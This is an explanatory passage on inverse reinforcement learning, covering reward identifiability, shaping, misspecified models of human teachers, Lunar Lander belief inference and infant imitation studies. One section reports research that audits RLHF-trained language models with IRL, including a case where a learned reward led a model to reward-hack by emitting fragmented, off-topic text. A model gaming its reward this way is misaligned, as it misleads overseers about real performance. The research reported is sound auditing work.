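where s′ is the next state. The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it is about to enter and pays the potential of the state it is leaving. Along a trajectory, almost all of these payments cancel:

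$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts, and the best policy remains the best.

In the lever example, let Φ be 4 in room x and 0 elsewhere. Pushing left then earns an extra 0.5 × 4 = 2. The reward for each step in x changes by 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2, from 1 to −1. This gives the alternative reward.

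The alternative reward fails in the learner's body because the expectation in the formula uses the teacher's dynamics. The bonus of 2 compensates for entering x, but the formula attached it to pushing left because that was how the teacher got there. If the learner had recorded it as a bonus for moving from s to x, the reward would have transferred. With the reversed lever, pushing right would be worth 2 − 1 = 1 and pushing left 0. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping written in terms of the current and next state leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics.

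### All the rewards behind one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a policy leaves open. They assume an entropy-regularised teacher, who maximises her reward plus a bonus λ for the entropy of her choices. She behaves like the taxi driver in maximum causal entropy IRL, with λ as the amount of noise: her policy is the one given there, with Q − V divided by λ. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

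$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here f is the reward, T gives the teacher's dynamics and v is her value function. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function. Each choice of v yields one reward that produces exactly the observed policy, and no other rewards produce it.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), since the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state.

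In the lever problem with λ = 1, setting v to 2 in room x gives the true reward, and setting it to −2 gives the alternative. In both cases v is 0 in y and about 1.31 in the hallway. We can't tell from the policy which reward is right, because the policy depends only on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what follows. Setting v to 0 everywhere gives a third reward, log π, which is about −0.31 for pushing left, −1.31 for pushing right and 0 in both rooms. It rewards the learner for acting as the teacher did, regardless of the outcome.

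*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who published a version in 2002, and stresses that it holds however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general state and action spaces and adds that the reward is also undetermined wherever the teacher's policy never goes. For example, the kitchen teacher never dropped a crumb, so the demonstrations don't determine the reward for crumbs on the floor.

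### What a second body adds

To separate present from future rewards, the learner needs a teacher for whom they combine differently. That could be someone with the same reward but a different discount factor, or someone whose actions have different effects.

Let D be the difference in reward between pushing left and pushing right, and E the difference per step between rooms x and y. For the original teacher, pushing left is better by D + E, and her 73% shows that this sum is 1. A second teacher with a reversed lever gains D − E from pushing left. The two rewards now predict opposite behaviour:

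| Teacher | Pushes left under true reward | Pushes left under alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original lever, discount 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Original lever, discount 0.75 | 95% | 27% |
| Reversed lever, discount 0.5 | 27% | 95% |

If the second teacher pushes left 27% of the time, then D − E is −1. Together with D + E = 1, this gives D = 0 and E = 1, so both teachers like room x and neither cares about the lever. The learner could also find D and E if the second teacher had the original lever but was more patient than the first. How often the teachers err is useful because it shows how large the differences are. If neither teacher ever erred, the learner could conclude only that E is at least |D|.

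Cao and colleagues prove the general version for two teachers who share a reward but differ in their discount factors or dynamics. The reward is fixed up to a constant if the two problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

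holds only if at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Symbols with a tilde belong to the second teacher. Each side of the equation is a shaping term, so any other solution would be a change in the reward that neither teacher's behaviour could reveal.

Strictly speaking, the lever problem fails this test. Nobody ever returns to the hallway, so adding 10 to the reward for each push changes no one's behaviour. This is harmless if the learner also has to leave at once, but a learner whose body allowed it to linger in the hallway would need to know how much had been added.

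Since the dynamics depend on the body, a teacher with a different body counts as a different environment. A person with one arm in a cast, for example, clears a table differently than usual, and the results she still achieves are more likely to be what she cares about. The theorem requires both teachers to have the same reward, but the cast may change what is comfortable as well as what is possible. The learner must also know how noisy the teachers' choices are, or it can mistake error for preference. Finally, the two environments must have the same states and actions, so someone must already have solved the correspondence problem.

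The environments also have to differ enough. Cao and colleagues point out that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. The choice of teaching environment matters too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where teaching in one yields a reward that works in both, while teaching in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failure in the first. The learner may not need the exact reward, however. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently independent dynamics guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully identified.

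In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics under which it watches the teacher. For each candidate, their method estimates how much the teacher's policy would change if the reward changed. If a particular change in the reward would leave the policy the same, no number of demonstrations under those dynamics can detect it. The learner picks the dynamics that would tell it most about what its earlier observations left uncertain. Part of its remaining error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and the rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal.

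They tested this with simulated teachers in random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten dynamics, then had to act under 1,000 new ones. The ten training dynamics either differed from one another to a similar degree or included some much more alike than others. The table gives the worst loss relative to the best policy, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly different dynamics | Unevenly different dynamics |
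|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner picks the dynamics | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, all dynamics in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |

A reward learned under a single set of dynamics did worse than a copied policy in both cases, which seriously qualifies the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. Learned rewards did better only when the learner had seen the teacher under several dynamics. When all ten training dynamics carried the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well on them.

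In a second test with 100 mazes, the learner that picked its own mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took them in rotation did with 100. It often picked mazes with no solution. When every goal was walled off, the teacher wandered at random, which showed that she did not prefer any of the squares she could reach. Villin and colleagues used small problems, a known noise level and rewards that are linear in known features, so the results are weak evidence of how many demonstrations a real robot would need.

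In games, a learner may be able to create the variety itself. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a learner whose moves change the situation another player faces, so each strategy the learner tries gives it a new environment in which to observe that player.

### Choosing a reward when there is only one teacher

Often there is no second teacher, but the ambiguity may still be harmless, depending on what the learner uses the reward for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a use of the reward as tolerating the ambiguity if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. Predicting the teacher's next push of her own lever meets this condition, but operating the reversed lever does not.

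Most methods pick one reward that fits the demonstrations and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards compatible with the data. They call this loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. If it is too large, the learner needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

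For the reversed lever, their rule is to toss a coin. Suppose all rewards lie between −2 and 2. One reward function that fits the original teacher's 73% makes pushing left 7 units worse than pushing right, and another makes it 7 units better. Choosing at random limits the expected loss to 3.5 units, and no other rule can guarantee less. For this purpose, the demonstrations contain no information about which way to push.

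A learner could also average over the compatible rewards. A common approach gives equal weight to all rewards within fixed limits. For the reversed lever this produces a tie, because the average reward is the same for the push and the room. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object that equal weighting favours policies that are optimal for more of these rewards. They construct weights that treat all policies alike, and find that the average then has a simple formula. For an entropy-regularised teacher it is log π, which rewards the learner for acting as the teacher did.

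This average is safe under the teacher's own dynamics, where the best policy for it is also optimal for her true reward, but it can be wrong in another body. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a ten-by-ten grid in which a teacher walked a few cells to the right and stopped, then reversed all the arrow actions for the learner. The learner repeated the teacher's actions as much as it could, although they now moved it in the opposite direction. With the reversed lever, the same reward makes the learner push left. Even weights that are neutral between policies build in an assumption about whether the teacher cares about what she does or where she ends up.

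*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses assumptions about sparsity and rank to narrow the choice of reward. Sparsity favours rewards with few non-zero entries, so it would select the true reward, which has one, over the alternative, which has two. But a reward of 1 for pushing left and 0 for everything else is just as sparse and fits the demonstrations just as well, and it fails with the reversed lever.

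### Recovering what a language model was trained to do

Some researchers now use IRL to audit language models, treating the model as the teacher and its text as the demonstrations. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to people's judgements of sample answers, then train the language model to score well on it. An outside auditor sees only the model's answers and tries to infer from them what the training rewarded.

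*IR$^3$* (2026) compares a model after such training with the version before it. It takes one answer from the trained model and several from the earlier version, all to the same prompt, and fits a reward that picks out the trained model's answer. It aims to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward. The paper acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) argues that earlier attempts inherited this ambiguity because they treated all pairs of answers alike, and reports that building failures into the training objective reduces the ambiguity.

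Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure the ambiguity. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. For each prompt, they took one completion of about 20 tokens from the trained model and one from the original. They then used Bayes' rule to estimate a probability distribution over rewards, whose spread indicates how much ambiguity remains.

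They treat each prompt as a state and the whole completion as a single action that ends the episode. This removes the problem with the lever. Because no state follows the completion, the last term in Cao and colleagues' formula disappears, and the reward can vary only by a constant for each prompt, which cannot affect the choice between two completions. The remaining ambiguity comes mostly from a shortage of data, since many combinations of feature weights can explain a limited number of comparisons. If a model acts over many steps, a reward for an action and a reward for its consequences can again stand in for each other.

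Bou and colleagues supplied the data in five rounds, and the distribution over rewards narrowed each time. They used the average reward from each round to train the original model. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by losing the topic, repeating itself or breaking off in fragments such as "Edit.And....". Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did while keeping the text fluent. On a second task, helpfulness, the estimated reward agreed with the trained model's preference in only about 73% of pairs, and a much larger model barely improved on this.

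The practical test is better evidence than the narrowing of the distribution. Bou and colleagues measure the spread with one number for all the weights together, which can fall while some combinations of weights stay just as uncertain. They also report that working in rounds gave a much narrower distribution than a single round, with similar accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so this difference must come from the amount of data or from the approximation.

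In the practical test, the learner was the original model that the teacher was made from. Both had the same features and produced text in the same way, so the test could not show whether the estimated reward would also work for a different model.

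## Lunar Lander players: when the teacher errs and the learner misreads it

In the lever problem, several rewards remained possible even though the learner knew exactly how the teacher chose. When the teacher is human, the learner doesn't know how the teacher chooses either. Someone may do badly at a task because she cares little about it, occasionally slips, or misunderstands how the equipment works. Each explanation implies a different reward. Atari's 1979 game Lunar Lander provides a clear example of misunderstanding the equipment.

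### Twelve players who misjudge the physics

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) asked 12 people to play a modern version of Lunar Lander. The player steers a spacecraft with a main engine and two side thrusters, and must land it between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. The flags can stand in any of nine places. Most attempts went badly, and the players seemed to underestimate gravity. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave "I understood how to complete the task" an average of 6.42, but "I didn't crash" only 1.17.

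Reddy and colleagues reversed the usual IRL problem. They had told the players the goal, so they treated the reward as known and estimated the dynamics that the players believed in. Their behavioural model is the one from maximum causal entropy IRL, except that the player works out the value of each action with her own beliefs T̂ instead of the real dynamics:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right].$$

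The index i stands for the landing site, and V and the policy π follow from Q as they did for the taxi drivers. The method searches for action values Q and beliefs T̂ that make the recorded button presses as probable as possible while satisfying this equation. In practice it minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} -\log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

where the first sum runs over the recorded presses, δ is the difference between the two sides of the equation for Q, and ρ sets the penalty for that difference. The usual way to learn dynamics is to record what happens after each action. That would not work here, because the recordings contain what the spacecraft did and not what the player expected it to do.

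The nine landing sites matter because many beliefs can explain the same play. If there were only one site, the method could account for anything the player did by assuming that she expects every button to take her straight to the flags. Instead, one set of beliefs has to explain button presses aimed at nine different places.

Seven settings control the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of settings and estimated how well each one explained the players' behaviour. Game speed mattered far more than the other six. The best fit was a game slower than the real one, with weaker forces and a spacecraft that takes longer to fall. A player who expected such a game would brake too late in the real one.

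The researchers could not check this estimate against a player's actual beliefs, so they tested whether it was useful. They built an assistant that intercepts each button press, predicts where the player expects the spacecraft to go next, and carries out the action whose real effect is closest to that expectation. After a short practice, every participant played 45 games with the assistant and 45 without it. Some started with the assistant and others without it, so that practice would not favour either condition. For each person, the assistant used beliefs estimated from earlier participants' unassisted games.

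With the assistant, people landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33; both p < 0.0001). Reddy and colleagues show the success and crash rates only on charts, but the differences were large compared with the variation between players. People also pressed buttons much more often with the assistant, which helped them keep the spacecraft steady.

| Measure | Without assistant | With assistant |
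|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "I didn't crash" (1–7) | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" (1–7) | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" (1–7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |

These results are good evidence that the assistant works but weaker evidence of what players believe about the physics. The assistant reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier for anyone, and the study had no condition that simply slowed the spacecraft down. Reddy and colleagues also mention that players may instead know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

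### What standard IRL would conclude from a crash

Suppose a player nearing the ground can fire the engine now or wait a moment. Firing now produces a slow, safe landing, which is worth 9 to her. She believes waiting will produce a quick, safe landing, worth 10, but it actually produces a crash, worth −10. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she waits about 73% of the time because waiting seems better by 1, and she crashes each time she waits.

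Standard IRL assumes that the player knows the real physics, so it treats her as having chosen a crash over a slow landing 73% of the time. It therefore infers that a crash is worth 1 more than a slow landing, which puts the reward for crashing at 10 instead of −10. A learner with this reward would crash on purpose. More recordings would only make it more confident, because the wrong reward fits them perfectly. Assuming a noisier player would not help either, because random errors can make her choose the worse of two options at most half the time.

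A learner that knows what the player believes sensibly concludes that a quick landing is worth 1 more than a slow one. But it learns nothing about crashes from her choice, because she did not think she was risking one.

Reddy and colleagues did not run IRL on the lander recordings. They tested it on a simulated player who moved around a seven-by-seven grid and was wrong about what each arrow key did (she might press "left" and move down). Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn a useful reward when it assumed she knew the keys, but learned an accurate one when it used an estimate of her beliefs. Another method estimated her beliefs and reward at the same time, without any tasks in which her goal was known. It did better than a random policy but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

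### Which errors in the behavioural model are harmless

False beliefs about physics are one of many ways people depart from the models IRL uses. Most algorithms assume that the teacher is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy-maximising. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational teacher, a causal-entropy-maximising one values variety in her own future choices. All three models are simplifications, and in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far the real teacher can depart from each before the learner infers the wrong reward.

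In their framework, g is the function that actually turns the teacher's reward into her policy, and f is the one the learner assumes. A teacher with reward R* produces the policy g(R*). A learner with unlimited data settles on a reward R̂ that explains this policy under its own assumption:

$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

The difference between f and g is harmless if R̂ is good enough for every possible R*. Skalse and Abate define "good enough" in two ways. The weaker definition requires R̂ and R* to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the learner cannot carry out an optimal policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

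| Learner assumes the teacher is | Harmless errors if optimal policies must match | Harmless errors if rankings must match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and even a correct model is not enough |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the teacher takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Causal-entropy-maximising | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

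The Boltzmann-rational model therefore tolerates quite odd teachers. Suppose a teacher picks the better of two options 73% of the time, whether it saves her a minute or an hour. A Boltzmann-rational teacher would err less often when an hour is at stake, so the learner's model is wrong. The learner still identifies the better option in every state, but it estimates the difference in value as 1 everywhere, so it cannot distinguish a serious mistake from a trivial one.

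The lander player does not meet the condition, since her most frequent choice leads to a crash. A causal-entropy-maximising teacher does not always meet it either. In the earlier example, two of the three routes share their first turn. If the third route is better than the others by half a unit, this teacher still takes the shared turn about 55% of the time, because it leaves her more choice later. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational would conclude that the shared turn leads to the best route. In Pittsburgh, models with a similar difference between them predicted taxi routes almost equally well, so good predictions do not show that the learner has the right behavioural model.

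### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, by either definition. In the lever problem, suppose the teacher dislikes pushing left (−2) but likes room x (1 per step), and everything else is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.75, the time in room x after the push is worth 3 to her. Pushing left is therefore better than the alternative by 1, and she does it about 73% of the time.

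A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 values the time in room x only as much as one step there, so it looks for rewards in which the push and one step in the room add up to 1. It rejects the true reward, which adds up to −1. It accepts, among others, the alternative from the previous section, which gives 2 for the push and −1 per step in the room. With the teacher's actual discount factor, the best policy for that alternative is to push right.

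Skalse and Abate prove this for any behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves the teacher's policy unchanged. Their result for dynamics covers models in which the policy stays the same when reward moves between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Almost any natural model of a teacher meets both conditions. An engineer can at least measure the real dynamics, although the lander players show that this may not be enough. Researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out which one a teacher used.

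These theorems require an exact match. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly the right ranking of policies, but their framework cannot measure how close either one is. They suggested using distances between rewards instead, and their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), treats the problem as a matter of degree. Most of the results still hold when the learner considers only certain kinds of reward, such as weighted sums of features, but there are exceptions. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if the learner knows that only a single transition carries any reward.

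### Can behaviour alone separate goals from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot avoid the damage from a wrong behavioural model by estimating the model from the same demonstrations as the reward.

A person's planner is whatever turns her reward into behaviour, including all her skills, biases and false beliefs. The learner sees only the policy π and has to split it into a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π. Any reward satisfies this equation if the planner ignores the reward and always produces π, so even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't rule out any reward. Seeing the teacher in more environments can reduce the ambiguity of the lever problem, but it may not help here, because the planner can be irrational in each new environment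 too.

The possible losses are correspondingly large. Whatever policy the learner follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst loss possible under any policy and reward. The coin toss in the reversed-lever example also guaranteed no better than half.

Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument has four steps:

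1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into an absurd pair. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does, together with a planner that looks only one step ahead.
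3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The opposite of the true reward is therefore about as simple as the true one.

In the lander game, choosing the simplest explanation of the behavior cannot distinguish a player who wants to land but misjudges gravity from one who wants the exact opposite but picks the actions she expects to serve that goal worst. It also cannot rule out a player who only wants to press the buttons she pressed.

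Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour counts as irrational, and the same person may change her mind. The claim that the true pair is more complicated is a conjecture, but the fourth step does not depend on it. The whole argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language, operations like reversing a sign are short.

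The obvious objection is that people routinely infer one another's goals and often agree. Few spectators would think the lander players wanted to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out IRL, but it means somebody has to supply such assumptions.

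### What the replies assume

One option is to learn a teacher's biases from tasks in which her goal is known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) represents the planner as a neural network that can adapt to the way a person plans. The paper's first algorithm trains this network on tasks with known rewards, then uses it to estimate rewards in other tasks. It requires the teacher to have the same biases in both sets of tasks. The lander study used a similar approach and assumed that the players wanted to achieve the goal the experimenters had given them. That assumption is reasonable in a laboratory game, but it would be hard to find tasks with known rewards that cover everything a person cares about in daily life.

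*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends this approach by training a model to predict the reward directly from behaviour, however poor. Training still requires examples with known rewards, and the predictions will be reliable only if new teachers make the same kinds of mistakes as the teachers in the examples.

The second algorithm from Shah and colleagues does not need known rewards. It starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit the demonstrations. Starting there excludes the player who plans backwards, but only because the researchers assumed that people are mostly competent. A teacher who is systematically wrong about something important, as the lander players were, may be too far from that starting point for the algorithm to fit.

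A more specific normative assumption is that people do as well as they can with limited memory, attention and time to think. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes apparently irrational behaviour to imperfect memory and estimates the details of a person's memory from her actions. It assumes that both the person and the learner know the real dynamics, an assumption that seemed to fail in the lander game. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) focuses on how far ahead people look, and lets this vary from state to state. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted the general idea. Behaviour might look optimal if the learner chose the right limits and the environment in which human minds evolved, but that would treat evolution's goals as though they were ours.

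A learner that does not model such limits cannot always make up for them with a flexible reward. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tested this in a driving simulation with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The researchers generated 100 trajectories from a simulated driver who paid more attention to some of these hazards than others, then fitted standard IRL to them. No combination of rewards, noise in the driver's choices, rate of purely random actions and discount factor captured the driver's behaviour adequately. The researchers chose this scenario to show that such a failure is possible, so it does not indicate how often it happens. Unlike in the lander example, the learner can tell from the poor fit that its model is wrong.

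A known bias can even make the reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with a prize on either side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so her behaviour does not show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize. This helps only if the learner models her as an optimist. A learner that models her as rational would have to account for her going near the hole.

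### How much damage small errors do

No behavioural model of a person will be exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this in theory and in control tasks with simulated and human data. According to the summary of their result in *Supervised Reward Inference*, when actions vary continuously, tiny errors in the model can in the worst case cause almost unlimited errors in the reward. But Hong and colleagues also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model. Under those assumptions, better models of people would reliably produce better estimates of the reward.

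The taxi driver with two routes shows why the size of that constant matters. If the routes take 10 and 12 minutes and her 73% should have been 74%, the estimated cost of a minute rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If the routes instead take 10 minutes and 10 minutes 6 seconds, then at a cost of 0.5 per minute she would take the shorter one about 51% of the time. An error of one percentage point would now raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, because the difference between these routes has so little effect on what she does. Demonstrations are much safer to learn from when the reward strongly affects behaviour.

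A bound of this kind helps when the model is already nearly right. The lander player's mistake is large by this standard, because it changes which action she takes most often. Her beliefs may also change with practice, though Reddy and colleagues assume they stay the same. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) model how such beliefs develop as a person learns. In a user study, they used their model to let a robot arm teach people to operate it better by remote control. Such teaching could remove some of the mistakes before anyone records a demonstration.

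## Infants and the light box: what the teacher could have done instead

The lander players made poor choices because they misjudged their equipment. A learner can just as easily misread a teacher who understands her situation perfectly, if the learner is wrong about her choice set (the options open to her when she acts). A well-known experiment with 14-month-old infants used a blanket to change a teacher's choice set.

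### An adult, a lamp and a blanket

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed infants of this age a box with a translucent panel on top. An adult leaned forward and touched the panel with her forehead, and the box lit up. A week later, 67% of the infants touched it with their own foreheads, while none of the infants who hadn't seen the demonstration did. This puzzled Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, because pressing the panel with a hand would have been easier. They suspected that the infants had noticed the adult's hands were free and concluded that she must have a good reason for using her head.

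To test this, the researchers gave the adult an obvious reason to use her head in only one of two conditions. In that condition she pretended to be freezing, asked for a blanket and held it around herself with both hands. In the other she draped the blanket over her shoulders and left her hands visibly free. In both conditions she then lit the lamp with her forehead three times. The infants could not reach the lamp on this visit. When they returned a week later, the researchers counted an infant as copying if its head came within 10 centimetres of the lamp in the first 20 seconds.

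Of the 27 infants who returned, 69% copied the head action if the teacher's hands had been free and 21% if they had been occupied. *Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, reports these percentages from the 2002 journal article. The 2001 conference paper gives 75% and 27%, but it also reports that 11 of the 14 infants in the hands-occupied group did not copy, which agrees with the later figure of 21%.

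Forgetting does not explain the difference. Six of those 11 infants pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling, so they evidently remembered what she had done. Every infant in both groups pressed the lamp by hand at least once. Nine of the 12 who copied the head action had used a hand first and already knew that it worked.

### Reading the same action in two ways

In IRL terms, the infant has to choose between two rewards. Either only the light matters to the adult, or using the head matters as well. Suppose the infant starts with even odds. With free hands, an adult who cares only about the light would use her head with probability 0.05, and one who cares about using her head would do so with probability 0.95. Bayes' rule then gives

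$$P(\text{head matters} \mid \text{head used}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95.$$

If her hands are occupied, both kinds of adult use their heads with probability 0.95:

$$P(\text{head matters} \mid \text{head used}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.5.$$

The action looks the same in both cases, but when the adult's hands are occupied it carries no information about the reward, and repeating it doesn't help. If the adult made a new choice each time, three demonstrations with free hands would raise the probability above 0.999, while three with occupied hands would leave it at 0.5. An infant who overlooked the blanket would reach the higher figure in both conditions.

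The infant then has to decide how to act. Its hands are free, so if only the light matters, it should use a hand, whatever the adult did. It therefore needs the adult's choice set to interpret her action, and its own choice set to decide whether to copy the means or only the end. Gergely and colleagues similarly argue that infants judge an action's rationality twice, once under the adult's constraints and once under their own.

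### Do infants reason like this?

One of the simpler explanations other researchers have proposed is motor resonance, the idea that seeing an action activates the infant's own motor programme for it, provided that the infant's and adult's postures match. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they bend down to the lamp. The adult did so only when her hands were free, so the postures matched only in that condition. This explanation relies on correspondence between bodies and needs no inference about goals.

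In 2011, Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (including Bekkering, one of the original authors) tested the motor resonance account with several new postures, including one in which the adult's hands rested on two balls on the table. According to Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, infants copied most in this condition and in the original hands-free one, as the account predicts. In a separate 2011 paper, the same researchers proposed that copying depends both on matching postures and on the action having an effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that the second paper's results have other explanations.

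Another possibility is that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket distracts infants from her head. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) let infants get used to the sight during a five-minute warm-up, in which the adult wore the blanket and played ball by kicking. She then lit the lamp with her head while her hands were still occupied, and 11 of 15 infants (73%) copied her. These infants had seen even more clearly that she could not use her hands, so the original explanation predicts little copying. Motor resonance also predicts little copying, because her posture still did not match theirs.

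The opposite manipulation gave a less convincing result. When the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table as distractions, 8 of 15 infants copied her, a rate that did not differ significantly from that in either original condition.

It is also unclear which actions an infant thinks the adult could have taken. An adult who holds a blanket through a whole ball game could let go of it, so she may seem to be choosing to hold on. In a 2009 study that Heimann and colleagues describe, 12-month-olds copied selectively only when the adult's hands were tied to the table, not when she was holding a blanket. Perhaps the younger infants thought she could have dropped the blanket, or they may have needed a more obvious cue.

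Heimann and colleagues themselves found no difference between the conditions in two studies with 63 children.

| Study | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues | 71% | 29% |
| Király and colleagues | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

Their procedure differed from the original in ways that may matter. The adult did not pretend to be cold, the children waited minutes instead of a week, and the younger group handled the lamp before the demonstration. The first three studies in the table were small, with 27 to 34 infants in the two conditions shown. The difference seems to be real under the original procedure, but Beisert's warm-up result is strong evidence that something other than reasoning about the adult's options contributes to it. The Bayes' rule calculation is still correct for a learner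 that does reason about those options, such as a robot running IRL.

### Which mistakes about the options cost most

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper, fuller one beside it. A robot that thinks she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

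In this model, the teacher is Boltzmann-rational, and the parameter β sets how reliably she picks better options. The probability of a demonstration is the exponential of β times its total reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options in her choice set. The choice set appears only in that sum, but changing it can change what the learner infers about the reward from the same demonstration.

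Freedman and colleagues simulated teachers and learners on four grids of 20 by 20 squares containing lava and a goal. They drew the teacher's real set of options and the learner's assumed set at random, but both always included the teacher's demonstration. A learner that sees a demonstration it thought impossible at least knows that its model is wrong. The table shows how much true reward the learner lost compared with one that knew the real set. The "best option" is the best one in either set.

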